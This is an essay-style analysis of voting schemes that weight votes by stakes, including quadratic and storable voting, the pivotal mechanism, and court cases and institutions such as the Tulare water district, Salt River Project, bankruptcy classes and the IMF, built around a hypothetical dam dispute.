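Asking people to state their own stakes doesn't work. Suppose each resident rates her stake in the dam from 1 to 10, and the rating becomes her voting weight. An upstream resident who honestly reports 1 gets one vote. If she reports 10, she gets ten votes, with no penalty for exaggerating. Once everyone notices this, everyone reports 10 and the dam wins by 600 to 400, as it would with equal votes. If only some people notice, the least honest residents get the most votes.

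Honest reports would be valuable. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) shows that a voting rule can do much worse if it ignores the intensities that voters choose to report. But it assumes that the reports are true, and a real scheme has to give people a reason to tell the truth.

### Paying for influence

The economist Edward Clarke proposed such a reason in 1971. In his scheme, the pivotal mechanism, people report what an outcome is worth to them in money, and the option with the larger total wins. Anyone whose report changed the result pays whatever the change cost everyone else. Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl, in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, call this cost the person's externality, meaning how much better off the others would have been if she hadn't taken part.

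Suppose three neighbours vote on a footbridge. Ann and Ben would each gain $30 from it and Carol would lose $50, so it passes by $60 to $50. Without Ann, it would have failed by $30 to $50, and Ben and Carol together would have been $20 better off. So Ann pays $20, and by the same reasoning so does Ben. Carol pays nothing, because her report didn't change the result.

None of them can gain by lying. Ann would still pay $20 if she reported $1,000, and if she reported less than $20 she would lose a bridge worth $30 to her. Carol could stop the bridge by reporting more than $60, but she would then have to pay $60 to avoid a loss of $50.

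One of the scheme's two serious drawbacks is that the payments have to leave the group. If Carol received them, she could raise Ann's and Ben's payments to $29 each by reporting a loss of $59. But if the $40 goes to outsiders, the three neighbours lose more than the $10 they gain overall from the bridge.

The other drawback is that people can cheat together. In the dam case, the dam loses by 120 units to 60 when everyone reports honestly, and nobody pays because no single report made the difference. If two upstream residents agree to report 100 units each, the dam wins by 258 to 120. If either one had not reported, the dam would still have won by 158 to 120, so neither pays anything.

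Under quadratic voting, a voter can buy as many votes as she likes, but v votes cost v² dollars. The first vote costs $1, the second adds $3, the third $5 and the fourth $7. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl argue for this system in *Voting Squared* (2015), objecting that one person, one vote gives no extra weight to people whose interests are stronger.

How much a vote is worth to someone depends on her stake and on the chance that one more vote will change the result. Suppose a vote is worth $2 to each upstream resident and $6 to each downstream resident. An upstream resident buys one vote, since the second would cost her more than it is worth. A downstream resident buys three. The dam loses by 120 to 60, just as it would with an accurate assessor. More generally, if a voter has a stake of u dollars and an extra vote has probability p of changing the result, she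 does best by buying pu/2 votes, so a voter with three times the stake buys three times as many votes. At a flat price per vote, she would buy either none or as many as she could afford.

This calculation treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. If the upstream residents are rich enough that a dollar matters only a quarter as much to them, a vote is worth $8 to each of them instead of $2. They then buy four votes each and the dam wins by 240 to 120. The pivotal mechanism has the same problem, because both schemes measure how much people would pay. Anyone who treats this as a measure of people's stakes has already made an interpersonal comparison that favours the rich.

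### Giving everyone the same budget

The obvious remedy is to replace dollars with credits that people can't buy and give everyone the same number. With 100 credits, a voter can cast 10 votes on one issue or 5 on each of four. Using all her credits on one issue gives her more influence over it but halves her total votes from 20 to 10.

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, which work without the quadratic price. Each person gets a stock of votes to spread over a series of decisions. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) gives an example with 55 people in one group, 45 in another and three proposals. Everyone in the larger group favours all three proposals, with stakes of 3, 2 and 1. Everyone in the smaller group opposes them all, with stakes of 1, 2 and 3. Under majority rule the smaller group loses every vote, and would even with a million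 proposals.

If each person had six votes and spread them in line with these stakes, the first proposal would pass by 165 to 45 and the second by 110 to 90, but the third would fail by 135 to 55. The larger group still holds more votes and could win any single issue if it cared enough. The smaller group wins only where it cares a lot and the larger group cares little.

The political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca defend an equal budget on principle. Under their Equal Quantum Criterion, which Angell and Huseby quote to criticize it, people may vote wherever decisions affect them, but in fractions of a vote that add up to the same total for everyone. Someone with property in Australia and the United States could cast half a vote in each. Goodin and Tanasoca object to giving people extra votes for having more interests because they think democracy requires everyone's votes to be equally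 consequential.

### Laboratory tests

The best way to use storable votes is hard to work out because it depends on how everyone else will vote, now and later. In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested whether this difficulty matters, using students at two Californian universities. The students voted in groups of two, three or six on two or three proposals in a row. For each proposal, a computer gave each student a random value between −100 and 100, and students earned money when the vote went their way. Each student had one regular vote per proposal, plus as many bonus votes as there were proposals.

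Most students cast more votes when more was at stake for them, though they rarely followed the best strategy exactly. With storable votes, groups of two achieved 38 percentage points more of the possible gains over random choice than they did with ordinary voting. Groups of six achieved 4 points more, and groups of three achieved 3 points less. The large gain in groups of two is to be expected, since under ordinary voting two people who disagree can only toss a coin.

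The 2008 experiment pitted three students against two, with opposite preferences on every proposal. Under majority rule the two would never have won. With storable votes they won about 15% of the time when each student had different priorities, and 22–26% of the time when everyone on the same side had the same priorities. Compared with majority rule, total earnings were somewhat lower when priorities differed and slightly higher when they were shared. The scheme seems to help minorities most when they agree on what matters.

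These results show that people can use such schemes sensibly, but they can't show that the votes measure stakes on a common scale. The experimenters supplied that scale by making a value of 80 mean the same amount of money for every student.

### Tests on real issues

Casella and Sanchez used real issues instead in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*. They recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the 2016 ballot, on bilingual education, immigration, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. Each respondent divided 100 points among the four according to their importance. Half the respondents then got one bonus vote to use on any proposition. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they chose between four ordinary votes, three slightly heavier ones, two heavier still, or a single vote with twice the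 usual weight.

Neither scheme changed any of the four results. To see what might happen in similar electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new samples from each group of respondents. A minority won at least one proposition in 35% of the samples with the bonus vote and in 30% with quadratic voting, averaged over four assumptions about how people would use their votes. The share of possible gains rose from 71% under majority rule to 85% with the bonus vote, and from 94% to 98% with quadratic voting, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

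When the simulated voters voted as the respondents actually had, total welfare fell in 28% of the samples with a minority victory under the bonus vote, and in 36% under quadratic voting. One likely reason is that people like heavy votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% of respondents chose the single heaviest vote, but only 24% should have, given the importance they had assigned to each issue.

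In 2019, Colorado's House Democrats had about $40 million to spend on bills that would have cost more than $120 million, and they used quadratic voting to choose among them. The year before, each of them had picked 15 bills, which produced what Chris Hansen, the representative in charge, called a "big blob" of bills with similar support. With quadratic voting, according to BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, 41 lawmakers each got 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills, and nobody put everything on one bill. The Colorado Sun (2019) reported that a bill on equal pay for women came first. Hansen thought the method showed more clearly what his colleagues cared about, though he accepted that many of the bills would have been funded anyway.

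Two of the session's most significant proposals, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, got few votes. Hansen believed his colleagues were right to save their tokens because both were certain to go ahead. If so, the tokens didn't simply measure how much each bill mattered. A sensible voter spends no tokens on a result she considers settled, even if her livelihood depends on it, because she doesn't expect her votes to change it. Party leaders also funded some low-ranked bills they considered too important to drop.

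The lawmakers voted anonymously, which Hansen hoped would reduce lobbying. In January 2024 a Denver judge ruled that the secrecy broke the state's open meetings law. Roberts reports the judge's view that the public had a right to know how its representatives ranked bills, in *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law*. The judge allowed the lawmakers to continue if they made their votes public. Goodland reports in *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* that the House Democrats adopted a different process that spring. Publishing the votes would have made representatives more accountable, but it would also have let them check whether colleagues had kept deals to trade votes.

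More recent trials provide little evidence about whether people's votes reflect their stakes. In *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) report on the Swiss city of Aarau, where 1,703 residents each spread 10 points over at least three of 33 proposed projects. Seventeen projects won, compared with seven that would have won under the standard method. Both results used the same ballots, so the difference came from how the points were counted. The new count gave each voter an equal share of the budget, so a bee garden that would have used 40% of the money lost to cheaper projects, even though a third of voters had supported it.

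*Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, by Bassetti, Chen and Dias, describes a pilot in Brisbane. Some councillors received the results of a quadratic survey of residents, and others received the results of an ordinary agree-or-disagree survey. Councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally closely in both groups. The pilot was small, and councillors may have been following their parties, so the result is weak evidence either way.

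### The comparison inside an equal budget

With only one issue, equal credits give equal votes. Each resident of the valley would spend all 100 credits on the dam and get 10 votes, and the dam would win by 600 to 400. Immorlica and colleagues find a similar result in a more general model that gives everyone the same power to impose costs on others. If the only issue is how high to build a dam, the result is the median of people's preferred heights, no matter how much more some people care than others.

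Adding issues helps only by showing how each person ranks her own concerns. Suppose the second issue is the valley's road, which would benefit each downstream resident by 2 units and harm each upstream resident by 1. An upstream resident has equal stakes in the dam and the road, so she splits her credits evenly and gets about 7.1 votes on each. A downstream resident, with stakes of 3 and 2, gets about 8.3 votes on the dam and 5.5 on the road. These numbers assume that every vote has the same chance of changing either result.

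| How the residents vote | For and against the dam | For and against the road |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to true stakes | 60 to 120 | 80 to 60 |
| One vote each | 60 to 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 100 credits each | 424 to 333 | 222 to 424 |
| 100 credits upstream, 650 downstream | 424 to 849 | 566 to 424 |

Both decisions come out wrong with equal credits, just as they do with equal votes. The downstream residents have more at stake in both issues, but they can't show this, because casting more votes on one issue leaves them with fewer for the other. To make votes on both issues exactly proportional to stakes, someone would have to give each downstream resident six and a half times as many credits, and would already need to know the residents' stakes to do so.

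The designers of these schemes recognise that they need a common scale. Immorlica and colleagues argue that without payments it makes no sense to ask for the true size of a person's stakes, so somebody has to choose a scale. In their 2008 article, Casella and colleagues assume that everyone's intensities have the same range and pattern, and say in a note that this "allows us to avoid interpersonal comparisons". They add that giving different voters different patterns would mean taking a stance on whose preferences are stronger. But giving everyone the same pattern is also an interpersonal comparison, because it assumes that nobody's preferences are stronger than anyone else's. The California study makes the same assumption, since it measures welfare by points and everyone has 100.

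The assumption that everyone has the same total stake is more plausible over a long period. Someone with little at stake in this year's decisions may have a lot at stake in next year's, so the totals may even out over hundreds of varied issues, though probably not for everyone. A family that depends on public housing, public transport and a state pension has more at stake in most budgets than a family that uses none of them.

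### Are equal totals fair?

Angell and Huseby reject equal totals even as an ideal, because equal totals would leave the people most affected by decisions with less control over their own lives. They also accuse Goodin and Tanasoca of "resource fetishism", meaning that they equalise votes for the sake of equality and forget what votes are for. Their example is Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with someone in Australia, which gives them the same interest in its border rules. France is more powerful than Sweden, so Albert's French vote already gives him more influence over the world. The Equal Quantum Criterion would therefore seem to give him a smaller vote than Brita in Australia, despite their equal interest in the rules. Angell and Huseby admit that the example is a little speculative, because Goodin and Tanasoca don't explain how to measure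 a state's power.

The example works against a version that corrects for the power of states. A simpler version that gave everyone the same number of votes, regardless of each state's power, would treat Albert and Brita alike, but the objection about unequal stakes would still apply to it.

Goodin and Tanasoca suggest that having many interests is like having expensive tastes, which other people have no duty to pay for. Angell and Huseby reply that giving one person an extra say in a decision takes nothing from people the decision doesn't affect. Albert's extra say in Australia, for example, takes nothing from someone in Peru. In the valley, though, the dam affects everyone, so each extra downstream vote reduces the upstream residents' influence. Still, losing your home isn't much like wanting expensive wine, and it's hard to see why people should have to save up votes to defend their homes.

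The best reply in defence of equal totals is practical. Nobody has to collect data on anyone's life, and no official can favour one side by adjusting its members' weights. Angell and Huseby acknowledge these advantages but call them beside the point, because Goodin and Tanasoca say they are describing an ideal. The advantages still matter a great deal to a valley that can't agree on an assessor. An equal budget may be the best scheme available to people who don't trust anybody to measure their stakes, even if it gets many of those stakes wrong.

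### Who runs the scheme

Somebody still has to decide who gets a budget of credits. Under the quadratic voting formula in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), an issue's vote total is the sum of the square roots of the credits each person spends on it. One person who spends 100 credits gets 10 votes. If she can register under four names and spend 25 credits under each, she gets 20. Groups can do much the same without breaking any rules. Four friends with different priorities could each buy 10 votes on their own favourite issue, or they could agree to each spend 25 credits on each of the four issues, which would give every issue 20 votes.

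Somebody also has to list the issues. *Qualitative Voting* (Hortala-Vallve, 2007) proposes a scheme like storable votes in which people spread their votes over a "predetermined number of issues". Whoever chooses those issues gains some control over the results. If the valley's list included a third issue that mattered only to downstream residents, with a stake of 3, each of them would cut her votes on the dam from about 8.3 to 6.4. Casella and colleagues left open how far people could manipulate storable votes through the list of issues.

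An advantage of such a scheme is that the people who run it have less to decide than an assessor would, and they decide it in public and for everyone at once. But in Colorado only the Democrats had tokens, so Republican voters' priorities counted only if a Democrat shared them.

### Voters who misjudge, and people without votes

All these schemes measure how much people think is at stake for them. Suppose the downstream residents haven't read the engineers' report and believe they would lose 1 unit each instead of 3. If they bought votes with money, they would buy one each and the dam would win by 60 to 40. An assessor who knew better would give them three votes each, and they would defeat the dam by 120 to 60. An assessor can correct for people who choose the right side but underestimate their stake, though not for people who choose the wrong side.

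Assessors make the opposite mistake when they overlook something people care about deeply, such as the flooded shrine. The downstream residents could spend many of their credits to protect it without convincing anyone that it mattered. But people could also spend credits on interfering in their neighbours' private lives, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey wouldn't count an interest in doing that as a stake.

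Equal credits have an advantage over reported feelings for people who have learned to expect little. A family that describes every loss as small gets the same 100 credits as one that complains about everything. But the nonprofit RadicalxChange, which promotes quadratic voting and tried it in Harlem, warns in *Quadratic Voting in New York City* that any new voting procedure may give unrepresentative results until the whole public understands it.

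Some people with large stakes can't vote. One of the California propositions would have required police to report undocumented immigrants to federal authorities. Those immigrants had the most to lose, but in a real referendum they would have had no votes to concentrate. A citizen who cared about them could have used her votes on their behalf, but she would have had fewer left for her own concerns.

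Children are in a similar position. Aarau let some children vote on its budget, but a baby can't say how much a dam matters to her. If 20 of the 40 downstream residents were children and everyone upstream was an adult, votes in proportion to the voters' own stakes would tie 60 to 60. The valley could give parents extra credits for their children, but someone would then have to decide how many, and whether a child who will live beside the river for 70 years has more at stake than her grandfather.

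## Who sets the weights where votes already follow stakes?

Some institutions already give people unequal votes because their stakes differ. *Voting Rights, Agenda Control and Information Aggregation* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, 2022), citing Brighouse and Fleurbaey, lists shareholders' meetings, creditors' votes on restructuring a debt, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Each counts something simpler than welfare, such as shares owned or money owed. In each case, an existing authority decided what to count, who would count it and who would hear objections.

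### Creditors in a bankruptcy

A US company that can't pay its debts can propose a plan under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code to pay part of what it owes and keep trading. The plan groups creditors with similar claims into classes, and the classes that would lose some but not all of their money vote on it. A class accepts the plan if the claims voted in favour are more than half of all claims voted and at least two-thirds of their total value.

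Suppose a class consists of a bank owed $6 million and ten suppliers owed $300,000 each, and they all vote. The bank is owed exactly two-thirds of the total, so no plan can pass without its vote. But it holds only one of the eleven claims, so it needs five suppliers to vote with it to pass a plan.

Under the same double test, the dam would fail because its 60 supporters have only a third of the stakes. A permanent ban on dams would also fail, because its supporters have two-thirds of the stakes but are only 40 of the 100 residents. Whichever side wants change has to pass both parts of the test, so the rule favours whatever happens when nothing passes.

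The size of a claim usually comes from an invoice or a loan contract, and it stands unless someone objects. A creditor with a disputed claim can't vote until a judge rules on it, which may take longer than the company can wait. The judge may therefore allow the claim temporarily, in whatever amount she thinks proper for the vote. Say a woman claims $2 million for an injury from the company's product, and the company says it owes her nothing. After a short hearing, the judge might value the claim at $500,000 for voting. A later trial could still award the woman the full $2 million or nothing.

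This judge does much of what an assessor in the valley would have to do. She hears both sides, sets a rough figure before the vote, and lets the creditor decide how to vote. The losing side can appeal to a higher court. Her authority comes from Congress, which the Constitution empowers to make bankruptcy laws.

Even so, when losses are very hard to compare, judges sometimes give up on measuring them and weight votes equally instead. In the bankruptcy of the Boy Scouts of America, more than 80,000 people filed claims of sexual abuse, and the court valued each claim at $1 for voting. The abuse and the compensation people could expect varied greatly, but valuing every claim separately would have taken years.

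The amount of a claim is also an imperfect measure of what its holder could lose. A loss of $300,000 might ruin a supplier, while a large bank might barely notice a loss of $6 million. An investor who pays $200,000 for a $1 million claim votes the full $1 million. Counting creditors has a similar weakness, since in 1997 a federal appeals court let a creditor who had bought 21 claims cast 21 votes. An employee can vote on the wages the company owes her but not on the job she might lose, and the town around the factory has no vote.

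Bankruptcy law limits the harm that bad weights can do. A creditor who votes against a plan must still get at least what she would have received if the company had closed and sold everything. A judge can also approve a plan that a whole class rejects, if the plan meets certain standards of fairness and another class whose claims it reduces has accepted it. The downstream residents would have no such protection if the assessor got their weights wrong.

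### Landowners in a water district

The Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District in California supplied water to 193,000 acres of farmland on a dry lake bed. Only landowners could vote for its directors, and each had one vote per $100 of assessed land value. Some landowners and a resident without land sued, arguing that these rules violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. By then, the Supreme Court had used that guarantee to require one person, one vote in elections for state legislatures and for local bodies with general powers.

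In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Water District* (1973), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the scheme because the district had a narrow purpose and landowners bore its costs. One project cost about $2.5 million, which the district charged to landowners at $13.26 an acre. Three small landowners with one vote each paid $46 between them, while the largest landowner, the J.G. Boswell Company, had 37,825 votes and paid $817,685. The weights were therefore quite accurate as a way of sharing control over that bill.

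Boswell owned about 32% of the land, so it had roughly the same share of the votes if its land was of average value. But landowners elected directors by division, and Boswell had enough votes to control six of the eleven divisions, which gave it a majority on the board. In the oral argument for *Salyer Land Company v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), the landowners' lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the district hadn't held a general election since 1947, because everyone already knew who would win.

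Justice William Douglas, who dissented with two colleagues, described what this majority did in the flood of 1969. In 1952 the district had floodwater stored in another lake bed, Buena Vista, to keep it away. By 1969 Boswell had a long farming lease there, and flooding it would have interfered with the next season's crops. The board voted 6 to 4 to shelve a motion to send water to Buena Vista again, and 88,000 of the district's acres flooded. At the flood's crest, the water stood 15½ feet above the level of the home of Lawrence Ellison, the landless resident who had sued, and only the levees kept it out.

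The district's lawyer disputed parts of this story at oral argument. He said that nobody had established a right to flood Buena Vista, and that the motion would have committed the district to a lawsuit that could cost it millions. He also said that 66 of the 77 residents lived on high ground and that floods there rose gradually. He may have been right about the lawsuit, but six of the ten directors present had ties to Boswell, and the people living below the waterline had no say in choosing any of them.

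The Court accepted that the district's activities might affect residents without land, but said that the same argument would also give votes to food shoppers in distant cities, since farmers pass their water costs on to customers. But a shopper who pays a fraction of a cent more for tomatoes has almost nothing at stake, while Ellison could have lost his home or his life. The Court had shown that not everyone affected could have an equal vote, but this did not justify giving Ellison no vote at all.

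Tenant farmers had a stronger case, because landlords can pass the district's charges on in the rent. The majority answered that a big landowner could gain votes by creating short leases for loyal employees, that public records often don't show short leases, and that a tenant could bargain with her landlord for the right to cast his votes. The first two are difficulties for any assessor. The third assumes that the tenants who most need a vote have enough to offer their landlords in exchange for one.

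Leaving people out of the vote can do more damage than measuring their stakes badly. Suppose only landowners could vote on the dam, and an assessor measured every landowner's stake perfectly. If everyone upstream owned land but 25 of the 40 downstream residents rented, the dam would pass by 60 to 45. Flanigan and colleagues' limit on the harm from rough measurement wouldn't help, because giving no votes to someone with a stake understates that stake by an unlimited factor.

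The small landowners had some protection. The district could adopt a new project only with a majority of both the votes and the voters, a test much like the one for a bankruptcy plan. The 189 landowners with up to 80 acres each had only 2.34% of the land, but together they could have blocked a project. The count of voters didn't apply to the board's decision about the flood, and it never included residents without land.

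Douglas thought that residents, tenants and landowners should all have equal votes, however much land they had, rather than more accurate weights. On the stakes principle, equal votes would have given Boswell too little say when the district billed it for $817,685. A single set of weights had to cover both bills and floods, and the people with most to lose from one weren't always those with most to lose from the other. Floods were still causing conflict in 2023, when Boswell and a neighbouring farm family clashed as Tulare Lake refilled, according to Valley Voice's *Ag giant, neighbors and authorities clash as Tulare Lake refills* (2023).

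### From irrigation to electricity

A note in the *Michigan Law Review*, *Sayler Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District*, approved of the result in that case but warned that superficial analysis in later cases could weaken the right to equal representation. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ball v. James* (1981) made that warning look justified. The case concerned the Salt River Project in Arizona, which farmers had founded to irrigate their land. By 1981 the project's territory included much of Phoenix and almost half the state's population, and 98% of its operating income came from selling electricity. Landowners still elected ten of its 14 directors with one vote per acre and the other four with one vote per landowner.

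Five of the nine justices upheld this. They reasoned that people who bought electricity from the project were like the customers of any business, whereas the project could tax landowners' acres and had pledged their land as security for its bonds. The test was whether the project affected landowners disproportionately more than the people who wanted a vote.

The ruling seems wrong by that test. The project had $290 million of bonds secured on land, but it had always made the payments from electricity income. The association the farmers founded hadn't charged its members an assessment since 1951. A loss was so unlikely that the landowners had little at stake in those bonds. Electricity customers, however, had paid about 83% of the cost of the water system over ten years. Justice Byron White pointed out in dissent that these customers had no vote on their prices, which no public regulator controlled.

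White also mentioned an option that appears in none of the other opinions. He wrote that even if landowners have more at stake, the Constitution may forbid excluding everyone else from voting and still allow unequal votes. A renter in Phoenix could then have had a small vote and a farmer a bigger one, which is roughly what Brighouse and Fleurbaey would recommend.

According to the Court's opinion, the landowners' weights began in a farmers' association whose members voted by acreage. In the 1930s the association wanted to become a public body so that it could borrow more cheaply, but state law would have given each landowner an equal vote, and many members objected. The association lobbied the legislature to change the law so that they could keep voting by acreage, and in 1936 the legislature did so.

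Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the majority, thought the legislature's control was decisive. All Arizonans elect the legislature with equal votes, and it had already given small landowners more influence by allowing fractional votes in 1969 and adding the four equal-vote seats in 1976. On this view the regress stops at an ordinary election, because people with equal votes choose representatives who may then decide that some votes should be unequal. White replied that states also create and control their cities, so the same argument would permit unequal votes in any city. He was right that this control is very indirect. A tenant unhappy with her electricity price would have to persuade a majority of state legislators, and most of their voters may not care about the issue.

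The system has barely changed. Axios' *Turning Point Action turns focus to SRP board election* (2025) reports that acreage still decides the seats elected by division, while each landowner gets one vote for the at-large seats. The owner of a house on a fifth of an acre therefore casts 0.2 of a vote in her division, and her tenant casts none. SRP's *2026 Unofficial District Election Results Summary* (2026) lists one candidate for the project's council with 912.11 votes.

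About 36,000 people voted in April 2026, nearly five times as many as in 2024, after a conservative group and companies including Google took an interest in the race. E&E News' *Turning Point turbocharged this Arizona utility race* reports that supporters of clean energy won an 8–6 majority on the board. This shows that weighted elections can be competitive, but Axios' *Clean energy team prevails in SRP board election* (2026) confirms that people without land still couldn't take part.

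### Parents and taxpayers in a school district

The Court had been much stricter about a school district. New York let people vote in some school elections only if they owned or leased taxable property, were married to someone who did, or had a child in the local schools. The state defended the rule as a way to limit voting to the people most interested in the schools. According to FindLaw, the man who challenged the rule was a 31-year-old stockbroker who lived with his parents and had no children.

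In *Kramer v. Union Free School District No. 15* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a New York law limiting who could vote in certain school district elections. The law excluded many people with a direct interest in school decisions and included many whose interest was remote. The Court held only that New York's categories didn't identify the people most affected accurately enough. It didn't decide whether a state may ever limit voting to those people.

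Land ownership in Phoenix was no more accurate at picking out the people affected by electricity prices. But the Court examined New York's rule more closely. New York needed a compelling reason for excluding people and a rule that fitted this reason, while California and Arizona needed only a reason that a sensible legislature could have had. The Court chose the easier test for the water districts because it thought they didn't do the normal work of government. It's hard to believe that a childless stockbroker had more at stake in the local schools than a Phoenix tenant had in her water and electricity. Courts can hear appeals against voting weights, but these rulings depended more on the kind of institution than on what each person stood to lose.

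### Governments at the International Monetary Fund

The IMF lends to countries that can't pay what they owe abroad. Each member country has a quota, which determines how much money it contributes, how much it can normally borrow and how many votes it gets beyond a small number of basic votes, which is the same for every member. A member gets one of these additional votes for each 100,000 units of its quota, measured in the IMF's accounting currency.

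A formula guides the size of the quotas. It takes a country's share of the world total for four things and combines them:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

GDP is a blend of figures at market exchange rates and figures adjusted for local prices. Openness is total payments to and from other countries, and variability is how much a country's foreign income and capital flows fluctuate. Reserves are official holdings of foreign currency and similar assets. The power of 0.95 slightly favours small countries, so a country a hundred times as big as another on every measure has a calculated quota about 79 times as big. The IMF then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

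Variability comes closest to measuring what a country could lose in a crisis, but it counts for only 15%. The IMF also measures it in money, so a poor country whose export income halves may suffer terribly and still account for a tiny share of the world's fluctuations. Argentina, for years the IMF's largest borrower, has about 0.7% of the votes.

The weights in the formula were chosen to produce a desired ranking of countries, not derived from a theory of stakes. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who wrote the original version in 1943, recalled in a memoir that his superior, Harry Dexter White, had told him roughly what quotas it should produce. The United States was to have the largest quota and Britain about half as much, followed by the Soviet Union and then China. Mikesell looked for a combination of economic statistics that would give this order.

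Even now, governments negotiate the quotas and don't have to follow the formula. China has about 6.4% of total quotas, and the formula would give it roughly twice that on recent data. The United States has about 17.4%, more than the formula implies. Any change in quotas requires 85% of the votes, and no country's quota can change without its own consent. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, less than its quota share because basic votes dilute the shares of large countries. The other members therefore can't reach 85% without it. The United States would probably lose this veto if governments applied the formula strictly, and it can use the veto to prevent that.

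The IMF's arrangement resembles Hermida-Rivera's stable voting rules, all of which give at least one voter a veto. A government that thinks its quota is unfair can complain to the other members, but it cannot appeal to an outside court. The IMF's authority comes from the treaty governments negotiated at Bretton Woods in 1944, when the United States had by far the strongest economy of the countries taking part.

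Reform is possible but slow. In 2010 the members agreed to raise China's share from about 4% to 6.4%, along with other changes that left the US veto intact. The reform took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress had approved it. In December 2023 the members agreed to increase every quota by half, which leaves their relative shares as they were. They also asked the IMF's Executive Board to propose ways to realign the shares by June 2025, possibly with a new formula. The members had not agreed on new shares by then, and in October 2025 they asked the board to draft general principles for the discussion by the spring of 2026. Agreeing on principles would not itself change the shares, and a realignment would still need US consent.

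### Token holders

Many blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers, let people vote in proportion to the tokens they own. Programmers call these holdings stakes, but they don't measure how much a particular decision matters to the holder. Someone with a million tokens may not care which of two software projects gets a grant, while a programmer with ten tokens may depend on the grant for her income. The counting is automatic and follows rules written into the software.

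*Swimming with Whales* (Zhang, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) proves that no weighted voting rule with a fixed threshold can guarantee power in proportion to holdings. In its example, five people hold 10, 90, 100, 200 and 600 tokens. If each token carries one vote, the largest holder has 60% of the votes and decides every result. If weights follow the square roots of the holdings instead, her vote decides the result 75% of the time when the others vote at random. She can raise this to 87.5% by splitting her tokens between two accounts.

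They also study a grant scheme on the Cardano blockchain, where the largest registered holding was about 50,000 times the median. The scheme funded their research, and one holder supplied 92% of the votes for that research. But another project won without the largest holder's support, so large holders don't decide every grant.

### Paying in and having something to lose

| Where | What stands in for a stake | Who measures it | Who hears objections | Where the authority comes from |
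|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bankruptcy | Money owed | Creditors, or a judge if someone objects | Higher courts | Congress |
| Tulare Lake district | Land value | Land assessors | Courts, which mostly defer to the legislature | California's legislature |
| Salt River Project | Mostly acres | Officials using land records | Courts, which mostly defer to the legislature | Arizona's legislature |
| IMF | Quota | Governments, guided by a formula | The governments themselves | A treaty |
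| Token voting | Tokens held | Software | Often nobody | Whoever set up or adopted the rules |

Each of these institutions stopped the regress by relying on an authority that people already obeyed, which seems to be the only way anyone has managed it. Some of these authorities are better places to stop than others. A tenant in Phoenix at least has an equal vote for the legislature that could give her a vote on the project's board, while a country that wants a bigger quota has to ask governments that already have the votes.

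Most of these measures also count what people put in, because votes are partly what contributors get in return for their money. The Supreme Court observed that California's landowners might never have pledged their land to pay for water projects without control over the district. Rich countries might likewise refuse to fund the IMF if borrowers could outvote them. These institutions would therefore have good reason to weight votes this way even if nobody believed in the proportionality principle, so their survival is weak evidence that the principle works.

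Bankruptcy offers better evidence, because a creditor's claim is at least an estimate of something she could lose. Weighting votes by claims works tolerably well there because everyone in a class has the same kind of claim, in dollars, against the same company. Stakes in the valley have no common unit. If the valley copied the water districts, most of the votes would go to whoever paid for the dam, and a downstream family that rented its house and lived by fishing would have none.

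## Is there a neutral assessor?

Neither side of the valley will let the other set the weights, so the obvious remedy is a neutral assessor. "Neutral" can mean at least three things. An assessor is disinterested if she has nothing to gain from the result, value-neutral if her figures rely on no contested view of what is good for people, and independent if she doesn't owe her post to any of the parties.

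An assessor can be disinterested or independent without being both. If the upstream residents hire an economist from a distant city who has no use for the valley's electricity or fish, she is disinterested about the dam but not independent, since she may want them to hire her again. If both groups elect a downstream fisherman they trust, he is independent of either side but not disinterested. A retired judge with a secure pension and no ties to the valley could be both, but she would still have to decide whether to measure people's stakes in dollars or meals.

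Nobody who assigns weights can be fully value-neutral, because they must choose a measure of what is at stake. At most, the residents can hope for a disinterested and independent assessor whose values they can accept.

### Judging one's own case

Lawyers have an old maxim, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, that no one should be a judge in their own case. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, traces it to the Roman emperor Justinian's code. In the leading English precedent, Bonham's Case of 1610, a college of physicians claimed the power to fine and imprison people who practised without its licence, and Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that this made its officers both judges and parties.

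Philosophers have given different reasons for the maxim. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that self-love makes people favour themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others too harshly, so they need a common judge to whom both sides can appeal. Immanuel Kant argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that people would need a common judge even if they were all good, because each would still do what seemed right to him and nobody would have to defer to anyone else's opinion.

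These reasons call for different remedies. If Locke is right, the valley needs a fairer assessor, and the economist from the distant city might be suitable if somebody else paid her. On Kant's view, her assessment is only one more opinion until an institution with authority over both groups appoints her, and none of the three kinds of neutrality supplies that authority.

Vermeule thinks the maxim is at best a half-truth, because public law breaks it all the time. Legislators in many US states draw the boundaries of their own districts and set their own pay. Federal judges decide whether laws about judges' salaries are constitutional. Sometimes this is unavoidable. In 1816 the Supreme Court justice Joseph Story pointed out that the final word has to rest somewhere. If federal courts don't have the last word on their own powers, state courts will have the last word on theirs. The legal philosopher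 Jeremy Waldron argues more generally that, since no chain of appeals is endless, some institution must always rule on whether its own view is acceptable.

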